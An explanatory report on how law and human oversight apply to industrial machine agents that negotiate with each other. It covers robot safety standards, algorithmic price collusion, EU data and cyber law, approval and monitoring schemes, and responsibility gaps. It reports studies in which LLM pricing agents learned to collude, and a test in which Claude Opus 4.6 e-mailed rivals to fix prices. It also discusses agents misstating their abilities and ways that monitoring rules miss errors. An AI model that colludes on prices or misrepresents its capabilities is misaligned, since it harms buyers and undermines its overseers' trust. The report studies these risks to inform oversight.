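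The United States has adopted ISO 10218 as a national standard, R15.06, which the industry association A3 updated in 2025. But the country has no equivalent of the CE mark for industrial robots, so a manufacturer can sell a robot with a learning safety system without a declaration or an outside assessment. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, has no specific standard for robots. It applies general rules on guarding machines and locking off their power, and it requires employers to remove recognised serious hazards. It can cite R15.06 as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard.

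Under the American approach, A would not have to determine whether its cell and C's robot form an assembly, or whether a new spindle makes somebody a manufacturer. A's duty to its own workers is the same whichever machines its agent brings together. But no independent body has to examine a learning safety system before it runs near people, so its weaknesses may first be discovered in an accident investigation or, as in the Holbrook case, a lawsuit.

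## Which rules apply when machines of different firms deal with each other?

Machinery law mainly protects people near a machine. When machines of different firms trade with each other, they can also affect prices, expose business data and give intruders a way in. In the EU, these matters fall mainly under competition law, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, none of which was written specifically for machines that buy and sell.

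### Spindle prices that rise without a message

Suppose supplier B and a rival, H, each sell ten standard spindles a month at 6,000 euros. A spindle costs them 5,600, so each firm earns 4,000 a month. Their sales agents adjust prices using past sales and each other's published prices. After a year, each charges 6,600 and earns 10,000 a month. Nobody at B or H planned this, and the agents never sent each other a message.

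Economists call this tacit collusion. If B cut its price to 6,500, it would sell all 20 spindles and earn 18,000 that month. H would then cut its price too, and both would be back at 4,000. Let δ be the value today of a euro earned next month. Keeping the price high pays if

10,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 18,000 + δ · 4,000 / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 0.57. For most firms δ is close to 1, so the high price can last. If H took three months to react, the threshold would rise to 0.83.

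Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs can find such a strategy on their own. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each price in each situation. After every round it corrects the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · (profit + δ · best estimate for the next situation)

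In the main experiment, two programs chose among 15 prices and saw only each other's last price. The experiment used δ = 0.95 and 1,000 runs of each setting. Across the settings, the programs gained 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned over normal competition. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the high level. The high prices therefore came from learned punishment, not just poor learning. The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

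The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average in the main setting. At one price change a day, that would take B and H more than 2,300 years. They could train their agents in simulation first, but a simulated rival may behave differently from the real one.

German petrol stations provide better evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred from changes in pricing patterns which stations had adopted pricing software. Margins at these stations rose by 9% on average, but did not rise at those without a local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The result depends on having identified the adopters correctly, since the stations did not disclose whether they used the software.

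*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that agents built on language models avoid the long training the older programs need, and that rivals may be able to exploit those programs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let two agents running on GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds in much the same simulated market. Each agent read the recent prices and profits along with its own notes from earlier rounds. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, most of all when their instructions stressed long-run profit, and less when the instructions pointed out that lower prices increase sales. A sales manager could therefore raise prices by adding a harmless-looking sentence to an agent's instructions.

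Such experiments usually pit near-identical agents against each other, but real suppliers will use different ones. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varies agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in a repeated price game and concludes that their collusion is fragile. One reason, which follows from the formula above, is that an agent whose owner tells it to maximise this month's sales has a δ near zero and will undercut its rivals.

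Bidding should also make tacit collusion harder than it is among petrol stations, which display their prices publicly. In the German bidding procedure, a losing supplier receives a rejection, which need not reveal the winner's price. An online directory that published the winning prices would remove this obstacle to collusion. Factory A's simplest defence is to invite more suppliers to bid.

Agents that can write freely may not need to rely on tacit collusion. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, e-mailed its competitors to propose common prices, and they agreed.

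### Parallel prices and agreements

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits firms from restricting competition through agreements or "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Suiker Unie* (1975) that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, but may not make direct or indirect contact that removes uncertainty about their conduct. It added in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel prices prove coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation.

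American law is similar. Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts look for additional evidence, such as exchanges of confidential prices, or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

| How the spindle price reaches 6,600 euros | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| The agents react to each other's public prices | Lawful | Lawful |
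| Managers at B and H agree on the price, and their agents maintain it | Cartel | Criminal price fixing |
| B's agent proposes the price to H's agent, which accepts; no person is involved | Probably an infringement | Probably an agreement |
| B and H rent agents from one provider, which uses both firms' confidential sales data | Probably an infringement if they knew or should have expected it | Depends on the evidence, but risky |

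In the third row, B is unlikely to help its case by arguing that none of its staff had read the message. EU competition law holds a firm liable for an employee who fixes prices without the management's knowledge, and the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm similarly, as something that remains under the firm's control. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has also pursued firms for inviting a rival to collude, even when the rival did not accept.

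The fourth row is harder because an outside firm does the coordinating, but two Court of Justice judgments from 2016 help. In *Eturas*, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system told travel agencies that it was capping their discounts at 3%. The Court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. In *VM Remonts*, a consultant in Latvia used one bidder's offer to prepare two competing offers for the same tender. The Court held that a bidder is liable for an independent consultant's conduct if it controlled the consultant, knew of the plan and wanted to contribute to it, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. If the provider's brochure promises to "stabilise" spindle prices, B will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the coordination.

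The American cases focus on whether competitors share confidential data through pricing software. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, any confidential data RealPage uses to train its models would have to be at least a year old. In 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed pricing software from one company, because they were not accused of pooling confidential data through it. Since January 2026, such suits have been easier to bring in California, where plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

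A has no claim in the first row, although it pays 600 euros more for every spindle. Since 2023, Germany's competition authority has been able to order remedies after a sector inquiry even if no firm has broken the law, but it is unlikely to open one for a few spindle suppliers. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed going further and banning pricing programs that have learned to punish a rival's price cuts. An authority could test a program by feeding it a lower rival price and recording its response, which it could not do with a sales manager. But a program in a competitive market also cuts its price when a rival does. The test would have to separate punishment from ordinary competition, and a firm could not easily tell in advance whether its program would pass.

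### Who may use the data the machines exchange

While C's robot fits the new spindle, it films cell 1 and measures the cell's vibration. The cell also sends its own readings to K, the firm that built it. A wants to show these readings to repair firm D for a second opinion, but K would rather sell A a maintenance contract.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, favours A. The official text on EUR-Lex defines the "user" of a connected product as whoever owns it or has a temporary contractual right to use it. K must give A the data that K can readily obtain from the cell, without undue delay, free of charge and in the same quality that K receives. K must also pass the data to D if A asks. K may charge D, but the terms must be fair and the price reasonable. If D is a small or medium-sized firm, K may recover no more than its costs, as the Belgian regulator BIPT explains. Machines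 that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to give the user access to their data.

A may not use the data to develop a competing machine. K may use non-personal data only under a contract with A, and not in ways that could undermine A's commercial position. So K may not infer from falling spindle hours that A is short of orders and use this in its next price negotiation with A.

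The Data Act gives A no right to the robot's data, however, because C owns the robot and is therefore its user. This is so even though the robot collected the data in A's hall and its pictures may show A's production. A therefore needs a clause in its contract with C, or in the directory's terms, on what a visiting robot may record, how long C may keep the data and whether C may train its agent on them. The offers that the agents exchange are mostly outside the act, which covers data from the use of products and connected digital services. K's forecast that the spindle will fail on Friday is probably outside it as well, because the act's recitals exclude insights that a firm derives through additional investment.

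K can require confidentiality measures to protect trade secrets and may withhold the data if A does not agree to them. It can refuse outright only in exceptional cases, when it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely. K must then give A written reasons and notify the authority. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the member states want stronger protection against leaks to countries outside the EU.

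### The article on smart contracts

Article 36 of the Data Act sets requirements only for smart contracts that carry out an agreement to share data. It does not apply to a program that pays C once the cell's vibration is normal. It does apply to a program that opens the cell's readings to D for 48 hours and then closes them, if a vendor supplies the program. The vendor must make the program robust against errors and manipulation, control access to it, include a way to stop it, allow its data and code to be archived, and keep it consistent with the agreement. The vendor must also assess the program and sign an EU declaration of conformity.

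The article is still in force, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 29 May, keeps the deletion. It criticises the lack of harmonised standards and points out that a stop function may be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can change. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), drafted by Brando Benifei a week later, opposes the deletion because it would remove minimum safeguards for automated data sharing. The opinion is only advisory because two other committees lead on the proposal.

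The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks start once Parliament has its own position, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports. The blockchain objection is weak in a factory, where a few known firms would usually run the ledger and could agree on a stop function. A and D would be wise to demand one from their vendor whatever happens to the article.

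### Forged requests and false claims

Now suppose B's sales agent receives an order for ten spindles in cell 1's name, with delivery to a warehouse that A has never used. The usual defence is a pair of digital keys:

1. Cell 1's agent holds a private key, and a certification body confirms in a certificate that the matching public key belongs to A.
2. The agent signs each order with the private key. The order includes the time and a number used only once, so that nobody can copy an old order and send it again.
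3. B's agent checks the signature with the public key, checks the certificate, and makes sure that A has not revoked it.

This proves that the order came from someone holding A's key, but not that the agent was allowed to buy ten spindles. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that besides an agent's network address or device identity, the recipient needs to know for whom the agent is acting and under what authority. A could solve this with a signed mandate, such as one that lets cell 1 order spindles for up to 10,000 euros at a time, for delivery to A's own address, until the end of the year. B's agent would then reject the forged order even if the intruder had stolen the key. If A had issued no mandate, the order would pass every check, and the rules on attribution would decide whether A has to pay.

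A signature does not protect against lies by its rightful owner. Suppose D wins the repair by stating that its robot can place a spindle to within 0.01 millimetres, when it can only manage 0.05. The signed statement proves that D made the claim, so A can use it to demand compensation for breach of contract. Under German law, A can also avoid the contract if D lied deliberately. C, which lost the job, may also be able to sue D under German unfair competition law, which prohibits misleading statements to business customers, but it would first have to find out what D had claimed.

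Checking such claims before the order is harder. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses A2A, a protocol through which agents of different makers delegate tasks to each other. Agents advertise their abilities on "Agent Cards" and can keep their internal workings hidden. Xiong and colleagues regard validating these cards at scale as an open question, and they note that hidden workings also make it harder to assign liability. A testing body could measure the robot and sign the result, so that D's agent presents an independent certificate instead of its own claim. That would work for a tolerance, but less well for an agent whose behaviour changes with each update.

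### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks, including C's robot and the agent that A installed in cell 1. Its duties fall mainly on manufacturers.

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| Since 11 September 2026 | Report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| From 11 December 2027 | Meet all requirements for new products, including protection against unauthorised access, secure default settings and security updates |

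Suppose the intruder stole cell 1's key through a flaw in the agent's software. The software's manufacturer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform the affected users, so A would learn that it should replace its keys. These reporting duties also cover older products, whereas the design requirements generally do not. From December 2027, manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years, and fines for breaching the main requirements can reach 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

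The Digital Omnibus may change where firms send incident reports under EU rules. The Commission wants a single European entry point, while the member states prefer one in each country, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

The act generally does not cover software that a firm only rents as a cloud service, unless the service is part of a product that needs it to work. If A rents its purchasing agent from a platform, the platform's security may depend on another EU law, the NIS2 directive, and on the contract. NIS2 can also apply to A, since it covers many medium-sized and large machinery makers. It requires them to manage security risks from their suppliers. The act also does not compensate anyone. If B has already shipped ten spindles to the false address, it will have to claim the 60,000 euros from the intruder, from its insurer, or from A if A was careless with its key.

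## How can people keep control of agreements they do not make themselves?

Digital keys and security updates help keep strangers from ordering in factory A's name, but they don't stop A's own agent from placing a bad order. Preventing that takes human oversight, meaning arrangements that let people understand, limit, interrupt or reverse what a machine decides. Einblicke's *For the Good of Humankind* (2017), an article in a German university magazine, reports on two scholars who wanted people to be "always able to intervene in time". One of them, the lawyer Jürgen Taeger, gave the example of a robot that notices a worn part, puts the repair out to tender and decides who gets the contract. Intervening in time is hard when supplier B's sales agent accepts an order within a second.

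### Approving, watching and setting limits

A's buyers could approve each agreement, so that the agent only prepares it. *Industrial Agentic AI* describes this design for riskier actions, in which the system holds an action that needs authorisation until somebody has recorded an approval.

People could watch the agents and step in when something looks wrong. They can stop a conveyor by pressing a button, but it is often too late to stop an order, because it binds A as soon as B's agent has accepted it. Watching is therefore useful only if the framework contract delays the effect of an order or gives A a right to cancel.

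Managers could set limits in advance, such as 10,000 euros per order and a list of approved suppliers, and let the agent act freely within them. These limits should match the parameters in the framework contracts.

| Arrangement | What a person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Reads each agreement before it binds A | Takes a lot of time, and offers may expire |
| Watching | Looks at agreements as the agents make them | Too late unless A can still cancel |
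| Limits in advance | Decides what the agent may do | Nobody looks at bad agreements within the limits |

Firms can combine these approaches. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around language models, describes agents that normally run freely but stop and ask a person when they detect a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. The review treats autonomy as a setting that a firm can adjust for each task and tool. A could let cell 1 move jobs to cell 2 freely but require approval for the first booking with any repair firm.

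### The load of 6,000 requests

In this invented example, A has 200 machines, and each sends 30 requests per shift, for a total of 6,000. A buyer needs two minutes to read a request, compare the offers and approve the choice. Reviewing every request would take 200 hours, so A would need 25 buyers on eight-hour shifts, or one for every eight machines. They might well cost more than the agents save.

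If a rule flags 1% of the requests as exceptions, one person can review the resulting 60 in two hours. But exceptions may not arrive evenly. Contaminated coolant could trigger 40 within a few minutes, and the last would wait more than an hour, longer than many offers stay open.

Suppose the rule flags orders above 10,000 euros, first deals with a new partner, and prices more than 20% above the previous one. It would have caught the order for 40 spindles, but other mistakes would pass:

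- The 12,000-rpm spindle for a cell that runs at 18,000 costs 6,000 euros and comes from a supplier A has used for two years. Nothing about the order is unusual except that the part is wrong.
- An agent that orders one spindle 40 times never exceeds the limit for a single order.
- If the agent fails to order a spindle that A needs, there is no request to flag.
- Prices that rise by 5% a month never trigger the 20% rule, although they are 80% higher after a year.
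- A rule that relies on the agent's own confidence does not help when the agent is confident and wrong.

*VReAct* (2026), a design for checking the work of language-model agents, explains that a fixed check misses any error its rule does not cover. A could add a rule for each mistake, but it would have to discover the mistake first.

To estimate how many bad requests the rule misses, A would need to check a random sample of the unflagged ones. Suppose 30 of the 6,000 requests are bad and the rule flags 20 of them. The other ten are among 5,940 unflagged requests. If a buyer checks 60 of these at random, which takes another two hours, the sample will contain a bad one about once every ten shifts, so A would need months of sampling to get an estimate.

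### How well people catch errors

Reviewers also overlook mistakes in the requests they read, especially when mistakes are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images similar to those of a baggage scanner. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that most of this effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty reactions.

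The figures come from images rather than orders, so they give only a rough idea of what A could expect. If the 25 reviewers missed 30% of the bad requests, they would catch 21 of the 30. The single reviewer sees 60 requests, 20 of them bad. Because bad requests are so common in that group, he or she might miss only 10% and catch 18, which is nearly as many in two hours of work as the 25 reviewers would catch in 200. But if the rule flagged only eight of the 30, the single reviewer would catch about seven, so the quality of the rule matters more than the number of reviewers.

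A second problem is that seeing the agent's recommendation can sway the reviewer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid about 65% of the time, although they knew that the gauges were reliable and the aid was not perfect.

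Experts are less easily misled by wrong suggestions, but they still make many errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were correct, the radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced were right in 46% of cases, the moderately experienced in 25% and the inexperienced in 20%. Similarly, a buyer who sees "firm C recommended" above the two repair offers will probably judge them less independently than one who sees only the offers.

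Other duties make people worse at monitoring automation. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people who also had to steer and manage fuel became poor at noticing failures of a consistently reliable automatic monitor after about 20 minutes. People whose only task was monitoring detected the failures very well. This is an argument against giving the exceptions to a shift leader who is also running the line.

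A can test how well its reviewers catch bad orders. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into real luggage scans to see whether the screeners notice. A could likewise add a few invented bad orders to the queue each shift and block them from reaching a supplier. Reviewers would then see bad orders more often, which should also help them find the real ones.

### Limits that move with a machine's record

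Fixed limits treat an agent with a good record in the same way as one that has just made ten bad choices. Beregi, Pedone and Preuveneers (2021), in *Towards trustworthy Cyber-physical Production Systems*, propose limits that change with the record, which they call the Manufacturing Agent Accountability Framework. It works as follows:

1. A planning agent turns a customer's order into a sequence of required steps and possible extras. Each step uses time, energy, money and material.
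2. The framework plots the total use of these resources as the order progresses. Some combinations are acceptable, some would make the order late or unprofitable, and some are physically impossible. A further area is for attempts that work against the goals of the plant, and an agent that makes one can lose its place in production.
3. At each step, the machine's agent has a "confidence region". It contains the next required step with some tolerance, plus any extras that the remaining resources allow.
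4. Each agent has a score from 0 to 1, which reduces the region proportionally. With a score of 0.31, the agent may use only 31% of the region's area.
5. After the order, a supervising agent compares the production records with the customer's feedback and calculates a new score, which the machine's agent cannot see. A good result widens the region next time, and a bad one shrinks it.

Waiting for paint to dry takes time, so an agent that only tried to save resources would skip it. Beregi and colleagues therefore supplement the resource plot with policy rules that a manufacturer can edit. In their examples, an agent may perform a task if it has the capability and the order requires the task, if the cost is below 17 units, and if all previous tasks are complete. Once either polishing or varnishing is done, the other is no longer possible. The program lists everything each agent may do, rather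 than answering yes or no to single requests, and the agent chooses from the list.

To help with the choice, the framework calculates what share of its room for manoeuvre an agent would have left. If the plan allows 10 euros for a step, the limit is 20 and the agent wants to spend 14, the ratio is (20 − 14) / (20 − 10) = 0.6. A second formula, for the effect on the whole system, subtracts the average ratio from 1, which seems to be an error. An agent that follows the plan exactly has a ratio of 1 for every resource, so the formula gives 0, although in the paper following the plan leaves 100% of the system's freedom.

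The example product is a hammer made from a head and a handle. An agent might add a radio tag that the customer never asked for, so that a construction company can track who has which tool. If the customer is pleased, the manufacturer can make the tag standard, and otherwise it drops the idea.

Beregi and colleagues simulated a year of production in a plant where 30 machines made hammers, screwdrivers, saws and wrenches. They varied the maximum score an agent could reach and measured customer satisfaction. With 30 well-behaved agents, satisfaction was highest when the maximum score was 0.31, and it fell sharply when a higher maximum gave agents much more freedom. With five ill-intentioned agents, the best maximum score dropped to 0.22. The system identified these agents and reduced their scores to zero, but only after they had done some harm.

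The simulation supports a fairly narrow claim, that some freedom can be better than none or a lot in a plant like this one. The researchers wrote the customers' hidden wishes themselves. The bad agents did tasks out of order or used too many resources, which the rules are meant to detect, so the test does not show how the framework would handle a bad agent that broke no rule. In 2021, the researchers had only begun to install the framework in a laboratory factory. Planning remained centralized, and no machine made an agreement with another firm.

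Beregi and colleagues also use "accountability" in an unusual sense. They explain that an agent generally has no person paired with it who could bear the consequences, so they tie accountability to the agent's reliability. The score limits what the machine may do, but it does not determine who has to explain a bad order or pay for it. Someone at A would still have to answer for the scoring rule.

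For purchases, a score has another weakness because it reflects the past. Cell 1's agent ordered sensibly for two years before the coolant ruined seven spindles, so its score would have been highest, and its limits loosest, on the day it ordered 40. A score should therefore adjust the limits only below a fixed ceiling.

### Checks before an action takes effect

Testing can also reduce how often an agent needs approval. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a scheme in which an agent must ask a person before every irreversible action, unless the skill it is using has passed tests covering that action and target. If A has tested how its agent orders standard spindles from B, the agent may order them without asking. A buyer would still have to approve a booking with repair firm C.

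A can check a whole plan only if the plan exists before the agent acts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes checks on a complete plan, checks on each action just before it happens, and checks afterwards. Checking a complete plan is safest because nothing irreversible has happened yet. But cell 1's next step depends on what B and C reply, so A can check only one step at a time, without seeing the actions the agent has yet to choose. Checks afterwards come too late for the current order, though they can help with the next one.

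*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check complete plans for robots that work together to assemble parts. An operator writes safety rules in ordinary language, such as that the pin must move before the gear. A language model translates the rules into formal logic, and an expert confirms the translation. Another program then searches every state the plan could reach. If it finds a violation, it returns the sequence of events that led to it, and the language model revises the plan, up to five times.

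Lim and colleagues ran 20 trials in each of three scenarios with GPT-5. The plans met 50%, 76% and 50% of the rules without the check, and 92.5%, 92% and 86% with it. The language model did not always repair a plan, but because the search is exhaustive within its model of the robots, a plant could refuse to run the plans that still failed. The search took 0.1 seconds with two robots and 25 seconds with four. The expert is a more serious bottleneck than search time in a factory whose rules change often.

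*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared five ways of checking an agent that responds to faults in a simulated chemical plant. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 fault scenarios. The table gives the number of stops for each language model and type of check.

| Language model | No check | Second call to the same model as judge | Simulation of the result | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and simulation |
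|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions only at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The fixed rules required the agent to support each action with evidence from measurements and records, not its own diagnosis. The rules helped the weakest model most, perhaps because the required form guided it towards a usable command. With Qwen and Mistral, no check reduced the number of stops. A second call to the same model was the least convincing check, since it may make the same errors as the first.

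Each combination ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance. The simulated check used a perfect copy of the plant, and the plant was paused while the agent and the check worked. GPT-5 nano's simulated check took roughly two or three minutes per decision, which would matter in a real plant. In one scenario, a drum was leaking, and the unchecked agent lowered the target level, which drained the drum faster. The plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46.

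In four other scenarios, the condenser lost its cooling, and none of the single actions that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated could keep the plant within its limits, so the best available choice was to call for help. A purchasing agent needs the same option. If no bidder offers a spindle for 18,000 revolutions per minute, the agent should ask a buyer instead of dropping the requirement.

The checks themselves can be wrong. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that designed metal brackets with real design software. The software's records marked 18 finished brackets as violating the mounting interface, but an audit script passed 17 of them because one component always reported the interface as matching, whatever the record contained. In the worst design, the centre of a hole was at 120.5 millimetres on a plate about 120 millimetres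 long. Wang and colleagues conclude that a successful software call does not prove that the intended change happened. Likewise, "order confirmed" does not prove to A that the right spindle is on its way. Their framework covers a single company and does not address how responsibility is divided between firms.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can do five things, applied here to cell 1's agent.

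| The overseer must be able to | What this would mean at A |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Know that the agent gives the latest month the most weight, and see that it wants 40 spindles |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | See how many of the invented bad orders he or she approved |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a failure risk of 10% rests on only 20 jobs |
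| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Book firm D instead of C, or cancel an order that has already gone out |
| Stop the system safely | Switch off the agent without leaving a half-fitted spindle in the cell |

Agreements are harder to reverse or stop than movements. A can override its agent before the order goes out, but afterwards it can reverse the order only if it has a right to cancel. If the cell also sells machining to other firms, switching off its agent does not withdraw the offers the agent has already made, which normally bind A under German law until they expire. A stop button for such an agent should therefore come with a list of open offers and, where the terms allow it, a way to withdraw them.

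Article 14 does not currently apply to machinery. It will not apply directly later either, because the Commission is to write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Until it does, overseers have only that regulation's own rules. From January 2027, these include rules on the power to correct a learning machine and on the supervision of autonomous mobile machines.

Cell 1's purchasing agent is normally not a high-risk system, so nobody has to give A's buyers these five abilities. A has to ask for them when it buys the software.

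### Workers who receive the tasks

An agreement between machines often requires a person to do something. When cell 2 takes over the pump housings, someone has to change its clamps, and the scheduling program may decide who. In the plant that Beregi and colleagues simulated, 24 of the 30 "machines" were manually operated stations, so scoring a station would partly have meant scoring its worker. They left the role of people in their framework for later research.

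Here the AI Act does apply, though not yet. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that assign tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A program that sends whoever is free on the roster is probably not covered. One that picks the technician with the fastest record of changing clamps is. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for systems that affect fundamental rights. From then on, article 14 will apply to a program like this, and A, as the employer that uses it, will have duties of its own:

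- It must give oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- It must inform the affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the system.
- It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.
- It must tell workers when the system makes or supports decisions about them, and in some cases explain its role in a decision.

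A could avoid much of this by buying early. In April, before the EU adopted the delay, Soares (2026) reported in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems already on the market would have to comply only if someone changed them significantly. Critics saw this as an incentive to sell risky systems before the deadline. Two other rules have applied since February 2025. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and they must take measures to make staff sufficiently familiar with the AI they use. Caroli writes that the EU has since softened the second rule.

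Employees in many German companies elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts interpret this rule broadly, so it can cover a log that records who approved an order and how long it took. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, employers have also had to inform the council about plans to use AI in work processes, and the council may bring in an expert to assess the AI at the employer's expense.

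The council's interests partly conflict with the need for evidence. A's lawyers want to keep complete logs for at least two years, while the workers may fear that managers will use the same logs to rank them. A and the council could agree to store the workers' names separately from the logs and look them up only after an accident or a serious loss.

### When the nearest employee gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame a human operator for a failure the operator had little control over. She names this after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the impact to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

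The Uber accident of 2018 is a difficult case for this idea because the safety driver was at fault, but Uber had put her in a job that people are known to do badly. American investigators found that she had been looking at her phone and named her inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention to automation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

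A's reviewer could end up in a similar position even if she wasn't careless. Suppose she approved the booking with C at 22:14, after eleven seconds, because 40 other exceptions were waiting. When the spindle seizes, the log contains her name and the time. It probably doesn't include the names of the people who decided that one person could handle the queue, or who set the rule that let the wrong spindle through without a flag.

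German labour law limits what A could recover from her. Employees normally pay nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence and often the full amount for gross negligence, which A would have to prove. A reprimand or a bad evaluation needs less proof. Ståhl and Romani argue in Social Europe that responsibility for new risks at work should stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology.

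A manufacturer can make unfair blame less likely by recording who set the flagging rule, who approved the staffing and how many requests were waiting at the time of each click. It could also let reviewers refuse a request when they have no time to read it, and treat that refusal as a reason to add staff or slow the agents down.

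## Who should answer when no person or firm is clearly at fault?

A record of who set each rule helps protect employees from unfair blame, including what Elish calls the moral crumple zone. Philosophers have also worried about the opposite outcome, in which a learning machine causes harm and nobody deserves blame. Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

### The argument from control

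Matthias's argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he or she had control over it. That requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who has control. An operator who follows it knows what the machine will do and accepts responsibility for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
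3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, in response to surroundings that neither the manufacturer nor the operator controls.
4. Some of its actions are therefore beyond anyone's control, and nobody can justly be responsible for them.
5. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

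One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average waiting time will approach the best possible value, but it cannot predict this particular wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias adds that people often cannot supervise such machines, because the machines are too fast or have information the supervisor lacks.

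The order for 40 spindles fits this description quite well, because the agent based it on what it had learned in use.

### What people still control

The first premise sets a stricter standard of control than people usually apply when they blame someone. People blame a driver who knowingly sets off with worn brakes, even though she does not know which car she will hit. Factory A's managers could not predict an order for 40 spindles, but they knew that their agent learned from recent failures, and they let it buy without a maximum quantity.

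Matthias writes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. In a factory, a safer system is often available. A program with a fixed reorder level would have bought four spindles, so giving up the learning machine is more realistic here than in his Mars example. He also dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform well does not rule out an error by one of them. But a firm deciding whether to run a machine mainly needs to know how often it fails and how badly.

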